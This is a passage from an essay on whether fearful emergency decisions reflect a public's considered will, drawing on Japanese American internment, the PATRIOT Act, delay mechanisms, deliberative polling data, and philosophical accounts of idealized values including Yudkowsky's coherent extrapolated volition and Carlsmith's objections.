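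This is a good answer because it doesn't require anyone to have panicked, since calm people also misread labels. Posner and Vermeule could object that nurses have done the same thing many times, whereas each national emergency is new. Holmes replies that people's reactions to a new threat are still fairly predictable. That seems right about rules for checking, such as having a second official look at the evidence before an arrest, but less convincing about rules that specify what the government must do. Holmes accepts that bad rules can make things worse. He mentions a five-step checklist that helped cut bloodstream infections by two-thirds in Michigan's intensive care units. A federal office then banned it for violating rules on informed consent.

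In *Can Constitutions Think?*, Holmes adds that people hate admitting their own mistakes but enjoy pointing out other people's. He thinks this is the main reason to give the power to correct a decision to people who didn't make it. He also describes an error that even a calm government could make. If officials announce that they will detain people on uncorroborated information, malicious informers will supply more of it.

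### The internment of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let military commanders exclude people from parts of the country. The army used it to remove Japanese Americans, most of them citizens, from the West Coast. According to The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006), the government held more than 120,000 people behind barbed wire for over two years. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944, in a case brought by Fred Korematsu.

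Congress set up a commission in 1980 to find out how this had happened. The commissioners blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Congress adopted nearly the same words in the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, in which it apologized and authorized a payment of $20,000 to each survivor.

Of the three causes, only hysteria fits the claim that the country was not itself. The prejudice was much older, and people often held it calmly. Federal law had long barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens, and California had restricted their right to own farmland since 1913. In December 1942, a year after the attack, Gallup asked Americans whether the people the army had moved should be free to return to the Pacific coast after the war, and more said no than yes.

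The hysteria worsened with time. Many West Coast newspapers were fairly tolerant in the first weeks, but demands for removal grew louder in January. A six-week pause might have led to a more hostile decision than an immediate vote.

Posner and Vermeule's warning about hindsight applies less here because well-informed officials had doubts at the time. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, told the attorney general in February 1942 that the case for mass removal rested mainly on public and political pressure rather than facts. In 1983 a federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction after finding that the government had withheld evidence contradicting the army's claims. Withholding evidence is closer to the deception Madison feared than to the passion he feared.

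The later rejection is weak evidence of what the public of 1942 really wanted. Almost nobody under 67 in 1988 had been old enough to vote in 1942, so mostly one set of people was judging another. They were right that the internment was a grave injustice, but they could be right about this even if most Americans in 1942 had supported it wholeheartedly.

Congress also apologized on behalf of the American people. In doing so, it accepted that the act was their own, as the nurse did when she apologized to her manager. If the internment had not really been the country's decision, the survivors would have deserved sympathy and perhaps money, but it is less clear that the country would have had anything to apologize for.

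### The PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The act greatly widened the government's surveillance powers, and only one senator voted against it. Because some members were uneasy about the haste, Congress set many of the surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made most of them permanent and set new expiry dates for the rest. The Senate approved the renewal by 89 votes to 10. Congress extended the remaining sections several times, with changes in 2015, before letting them lapse in 2020.

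Anyone who thinks the 1988 apology showed what Americans really wanted in 1942 should also think the 2006 renewal showed what they really wanted in 2001. Many critics of both policies would accept only the first conclusion. They may say that Congress was still frightened in 2006, and perhaps it was. But a critic who counts every repeal as calm and every renewal as fearful is judging which vote was authentic by whether they approve of the outcome, much as people did in the experiments on the true self.

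There are better reasons to be cautious about the renewal. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one section of the Act to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Most citizens and many members of Congress did not know this when Congress renewed the section, so they had endorsed the law only as they understood it. Members also knew that voters would blame them if they let a power lapse and an attack followed, but that few voters would ever notice the surveillance. Once Congress had made a section permanent, its later silence was little evidence of support, because repealing the section would have required a new law.

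Even if every member had known everything in 2006 and voted without fear, making the renewal a considered decision, the 2001 vote might still have been hasty. Similarly, a woman who accepts a marriage proposal on impulse may be glad of it five years later. Her gladness is a good reason to stay married, but it doesn't show that she thought about the proposal before accepting it.

### Ways to build in delay

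Lawmakers who worry about haste can choose among several ways to delay a decision, which differ mainly in whether the government may act before the delay ends.

| Device | Can the government act at once? | How the decision comes up again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry clause | Yes | The law ends unless legislators renew it | Renewal can become routine |
| Two votes separated by an election | No | A newly elected legislature votes again | Much too slow for an emergency |
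| Waiting period | No | Legislators take the final vote, or the law takes effect, after a set time | Fear may grow during the wait |
| Rising majorities | Yes | Each renewal needs more votes than the last | A minority can end a power that is still needed |

Expiry clauses are popular because the government gives up almost nothing at the start, which is also why they can achieve little. In November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It then kept renewing or replacing the temporary powers for about 25 years, until it passed a permanent law in 2000.

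Ackerman proposed preventing routine renewal of emergency powers by making renewal progressively harder. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) would let a simple majority of legislators approve the powers for two months. The next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and any further extension 80%. The government would get its powers easily at first, when people are most afraid and know least, but after six months it would have to persuade most of its opponents.

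Sweden's parliament can normally change the constitution only by voting for the change twice, with a general election in between. This gives voters a say and suits changes meant to last. But legislators seldom want to restrict themselves this way. Elster predicted that parliaments writing their own constitutions would avoid both this requirement and compulsory referendums. In post-communist Eastern Europe, he found that only Romania was an exception.

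Waiting periods for ordinary laws are usually short. In Denmark, two-fifths of the members of parliament can delay the final reading of most bills by twelve weekdays. But the constitution exempts bills too urgent to wait, and a frightened majority is likely to think its bill is that urgent.

The exemption exists because delay can kill people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new power of detention would give the police a one in fifty chance, over two weeks, of preventing a bomb that would kill a hundred people. A two-week wait would then result in two more deaths on average. Suppose also that the police would wrongly hold two hundred people for four months under the law, and that the wait has a one in four chance of leading members to drop it. The wait would then spare an average of fifty people from wrongful detention. Members who were completely calm could still disagree about whether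 the wait was worth it.

Opponents can also stall to get their way, so Elster recommended that constitutional assemblies work to a deadline. He thought a new constitution should take effect only some time after its adoption, to weaken short-term and partisan motives, but he conceded that countries in a crisis can rarely wait that long.

### The assembly's detention law

A waiting period would have been risky for the assembly that voted two nights after the bomb, because nobody knew whether there would be a second one. An expiry clause would have served it better. The members could have given the police the power for thirty days and required a judge to see the evidence against each suspect within two days. They would then have had to vote again to renew it a month after the attack, when they knew whom the police had arrested and what the arrests had achieved. The judge's review would also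 have given some protection to a man whose neighbour had reported him out of spite.

Four months later, most members regret the law. Whether they can rightly say that the vote was never really theirs depends on what happened the week they voted. If the interior minister told them that the police had a list of known bombers, and the list was guesswork, they have a serious complaint, and they would have it even if they had voted calmly. If nobody misled them and they have learned nothing important since, it is more accurate to say that they changed their minds.

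The man who spent those four months in a cell may deserve compensation because the state locked him up without good reason. He doesn't have to prove that anyone panicked. His claim might even be harder to press if the members could disown their vote, because he would be seeking compensation from the state for something its own legislature said it had not really done.

If the members want a rule that all emergency laws expire after thirty days, they should probably adopt it soon, while they are calm enough to see the point of it and still embarrassed enough to vote for it. If Elster is right that people seldom agree on such rules without some urgency, the members may never adopt it once a few quiet years have passed.

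## What a public would decide after calm discussion

Someone who doubts that the detention law expressed what the country wanted could ask what citizens would think of it after discussing it calmly. One way to find out is to have some citizens discuss the law and then ask them. Another is to imagine what everyone would want if they knew more and thought better. Both methods replace the opinion people have with an improved one, and somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement.

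### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed deliberative polling because most citizens have little reason to study public questions. One opinion among millions rarely makes a difference, so people pick up what they can from headlines and friends.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Researchers draw a random sample of the public and question its members before they have read anything. An advisory committee with differing views checks a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal. The participants then meet, usually over a long weekend, in randomly assigned small groups, where trained moderators try to get both sides of each question heard. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of opposing experts. Participants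 don't have to reach a verdict or vote by show of hands. At the end, they answer the original questions again in private. A control group answers the same questions over the same period without the briefing or discussions. This helps researchers separate the effect of the event from the effect of the news.

Organizers have used the method 150 times around the world, according to *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, a notice of Fishkin's book by CASBS, a Stanford research centre.

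### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters gathered in Dallas for an event called America in One Room, and 844 others served as the control group. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and his colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized, meaning that majorities of Republicans and Democrats took opposite sides and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme rating. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties' average ratings moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26.

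| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.30, 2.39 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64, 6.11 | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Require zero carbon emissions from vehicles | 3.25, 3.15 | 6.90, 6.09 | 3.66, 2.94 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 7.00, 6.47 | 3.90, 3.21 | 3.07, 3.26 |

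A gap can narrow without the two sides meeting in the middle. Both parties became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, and the gap shrank because Republicans moved further than Democrats, though 34% of Republicans still wanted fewer refugees on the Sunday, down from 65%. On vehicle emissions, most of the movement was among Democrats. After a weekend of careful discussion in Dallas, the sample still had majorities and minorities, so the event did not reveal a single considered will of the American public.

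Discussion doesn't always make people more cautious about using force, either. At a later event in Philadelphia, 175 Pennsylvania voters considered 65 proposals, and the share who favored giving Taiwan military support if China invaded rose from 35% to 69% (Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*). Support for free college tuition fell from 59% to 47%. The organizers' announcement compares the voters' views only with their own earlier views, so it is weaker evidence than the Dallas results. The Stanford lab did recruit a control group for an October 2025 national poll on laws about automated decisions, comparing 202 participants with 273 other Americans (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). A critic of the detention law who demanded a deliberative poll might find that support for the law rose.

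### Whether the changes last

In July 2020, ten months after the Dallas weekend, the researchers asked the participants and the control group the policy questions again. They combined answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 by July. The long-term effects on policy opinions seemed to disappear when the researchers compared the participants with the control group.

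Voting was different. In October 2020, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a lasting "civic awakening", since participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. The participants were also slightly more liberal and better educated than the controls at the start, which probably explains part of the gap. But a model that allowed for such differences still underestimated Biden's support among participants with moderate views.

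Opinions held up better after a 2023 online poll on election rules. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote after prison rose from 50% to 65%, and was 58% three months later (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, a follow-up study). Three months is a much shorter gap than ten, though, and the study's summary focuses on changes that lasted, so it can't show how often changes last. Siu reports "some persistent opinion changes" among more than 400 young people who met in July 2024 (*The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, a 2025 conference paper).

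Fishkin and his colleagues say that for public consultation it "would not matter crucially" if opinions reverted. They want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and they expect memories to fade once participants go home to their usual friends and news. This position is reasonable, but it limits what an organizer can claim. Participants deliberated before giving their opinions that Sunday, but those opinions did not last, so an organizer who relies on them can't also claim that they show what the public wants over the long run.

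### Groups that talk themselves further apart

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes people more extreme. When most members of a group lean one way, they hear more arguments for that side, and they also shift to keep up with one another. He called this the law of group polarization. In an experiment in Colorado in 2005, he and two colleagues had liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. Both the liberals and the conservatives generally held more extreme views afterward.

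Fishkin and colleagues reply that they designed their polls to prevent this. Random assignment mixes the groups, the briefing supplies arguments that participants might not have raised themselves, and private questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. The Dallas results support them, at least for issues on which the parties began far apart.

Other results are more mixed. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two international online polls about virtual worlds and generative AI. In the larger poll, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among people who took part in discussions and on 2 among the controls. In the smaller poll, it grew on 4 of 44 questions in the discussion group and 1 among the controls. They cite an earlier review of eighty papers, in which about as many reported more polarization after deliberation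 as reported less.

They also asked whether people changed places. For any two participants, one can check which of them favoured a proposal more before the discussion, and whether the same person still did afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is

τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

The typical value in the larger poll was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for controls. This means that about 38 in every 100 pairs swapped after discussion, compared with about 35 in 100 when people merely answered the same questions twice. Discussion added some reshuffling on almost every question. But many people seem to have had no firm opinion about governing virtual worlds beforehand. If so, they formed a view over the weekend more than they uncovered one they already held.

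In a third poll, held at American colleges, Goyal and colleagues compared what people said in each room with how opinions there changed. Rooms where speakers were more supportive of a proposal tended to move towards it, and so did members who hadn't spoken on the subject. The link was stronger where speakers gave more examples and anecdotes, though a good anecdote isn't always a good reason to change one's mind. The analysis can't establish that the speeches caused the shifts, but if they did, a participant might have reached a different considered opinion in a different room.

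### Who writes the briefing

An organizer can influence the result without lying, by leaving options out of the briefing. Suppose the briefing for a poll on the detention law offers two choices, holding suspects for four months without charge or releasing them at once. Participants may discuss these fairly for three days without considering a two-day limit on detention. The advisory committee is meant to catch such omissions, but its members are most likely to notice a missing opinion when one of them holds it.

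In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is evidence against obvious influence by moderators, but people don't always notice when someone influences them. The choice of subjects also matters. On average, the Dallas participants moved to the left on immigration, the environment, health and foreign policy, and to the right on the economy. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation can move people in either direction depending on the issues selected. A claim that Americans become more liberal when they think things over would therefore partly reflect which subjects the organizers chose.

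### Whether a sample can speak for everyone

Most of the public would not take part in the deliberation, however good the briefing. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if a sample's conclusions settled policy, everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they had not chosen and could not hold to account. The participants resembled the public when they arrived, but the weekend was meant to change how they thought. A citizen who disagrees with the majority in the sample also has no particular reason to think she would have joined it had she taken part.

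Fishkin and his colleagues treat the results as a recommendation, so officials can learn from a sample's advice without claiming that it is the public's decision. Fishkin would also like many more people to deliberate. In 2004 he and Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday before elections on which all citizens could do so, and his team has since built an online platform for large numbers of small groups. Deliberation on this scale would take far more of citizens' time, but it would answer Lafont better than any improvement in sampling, because citizens who had discussed a question themselves would have less need to defer to anyone.

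### The long reflection

Some philosophers have imagined the whole of humanity deliberating for as long as it takes. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), divides humanity's future into three stages. People first make themselves safe from catastrophes that could end or permanently ruin their future, which he thinks include engineered pandemics and badly controlled AI. They then work out what kind of future would be best, in a stage he calls the long reflection. Most people would carry on with ordinary life during this stage, but humanity would avoid drastic actions that it could not undo. People would try to bring about the best future only in the third stage.

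William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks it would be worth spending centuries on a long reflection before people took steps such as spreading to other stars. He thinks this is unlikely to happen, but treats it as an ideal that people can approach by keeping their options open, tolerating many ways of living and letting better arguments win over time.

One difficulty is that some irreversible decisions can't wait. Suppose a medieval tower is leaning over a busy street, and engineers think it may fall within a week. Demolishing it would be permanent, but if the councillors first take time to reflect on the value of old buildings, it may fall on somebody. A decision to wait can therefore do harm that is harder to undo than the loss of the tower.

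Ord and MacAskill can reply that people should postpone only what can safely wait, and should otherwise prefer the option that leaves more choices open for later. The council, for example, could close the street and prop up the tower. But sometimes every option rules out some later choice, and then people have to use the judgment they have. Deliberative polls are also too slow for most emergencies. A government could hold one on emergency powers in a quiet year, but calm participants may misjudge how much they will want protection after a bombing, as women misjudged before labour how much they would want pain relief.

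Someone might also refuse to wait. If one country started settling other planets while the rest were still reflecting, somebody would have to stop it, and whoever had the power to do that could impose other things too. MacAskill calls it the lock-in paradox that people may have to fix some rules firmly now to keep most questions open. He accepts this drawback, but the people who fix those rules will have to do so before the reflection that the rules protect.

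### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed predicting the result of calm public discussion instead of waiting for it. He was asking what goal programmers should give to an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He didn't trust them, or anyone else, to write down the right moral principles, so he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and start from that.

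Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew the facts. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what she would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wished she were, and had developed further alongside other people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation, gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations. The volition is "coherent" where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree.

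Yudkowsky comes close to Frankfurt when he considers a person's wish to be a different sort of person. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve must be stopped from hurting people, but in fact he simply hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Fred already has this hope, which is a desire about his own desires. But Yudkowsky also relies on how the hope would grow over the years and on what a less hateful Fred would think, whereas Frankfurt asked only what a person wants when he acts.

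Yudkowsky named three signs that such predictions could go wrong. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" is how much they contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person now. The greater these are, the less the AI should do based on the prediction, and it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If it were 80% likely that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand, Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Before he finished the paper, he had begun to doubt whether such rules belonged in the AI's initial design.

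Yudkowsky was much stricter about people who claim to know what others really want. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Isaiah Berlin would have had little reason to object. Yudkowsky would not support a minister who defended the detention law by appealing to the public's extrapolated volition.

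### Carlsmith's objections to idealized values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was attracted to the more general view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he explains why this view came to trouble him.

A person can become better informed in many ways, and these may lead her to different views. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks the novel would corrupt her, but if she reads it, she will think it has shown her the truth about life. Even if her idealized self eventually reads every book, the order may affect which views she ends up with. The same problem arises on a small scale for the participant who might have changed her mind if she had joined the discussion in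 the room next door.

There also seems to be no neutral way to choose among these routes. One could start with full information, but facts alone don't settle a conflict between two things a person values for their own sake. They also don't establish why her idealized self should be calm rather than heated, or more imaginative than she is now. One could instead use whichever procedure she now prefers, but she may be torn about that, or prefer a bad one. Using the procedure her idealized self would prefer is circular, because she would already need a procedure to work out what that self would prefer.

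A person's considered self may also want things that are alien to her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being can't explain the appeal, says it is a little like happiness, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can see what is good about the puppies, but he can't tell whether his enlarged self has discovered something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about.

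The most hopeful reply is that different ways of idealizing people may converge, or at least agree on a good deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. Likewise, citizens idealized in many different ways might nearly all reject holding a man for four months on a spiteful neighbour's word, while disagreeing about whether the police may hold him for two days. This reply works best for ruling things out, and Yudkowsky was also most willing to trust his predictions when they did that.

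### Watson's question again

Yudkowsky tried to avoid imposing a procedure from outside by proposing to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they themselves would want. Carlsmith asks why people's wishes about their wishes should have authority over everything else they want, which is much the same objection Watson made to Frankfurt.

Yudkowsky defends the importance of extrapolated wishes on the grounds that every moral argument passes through a human mind, so a process that extrapolates human minds already includes every such argument. At best, this shows that the process leaves no argument out. It doesn't explain why the conclusions of hypothetical people should overrule those of actual people.

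Deliberative polls face the question in a milder form, because their participants are real. Fishkin can argue that the Dallas voters' opinions on Sunday should count for more than their opinions the following July because on Sunday they had balanced information and had given both sides a fair hearing. These are good reasons to think the Sunday opinions were better informed. But after ten months of living with the issues at home, the voters had largely returned to their earlier views, which were also their own.

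Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how much authority to give an idealized self, but that the idealized self can't make that choice for them. Something similar happened in Ireland, where an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens held five weekends of hearings and discussion and in 2017 recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. The recommendation didn't change the law by itself. The ban ended because about two-thirds of voters in a referendum the following year, almost none of whom had taken part in the assembly, chose to remove it.
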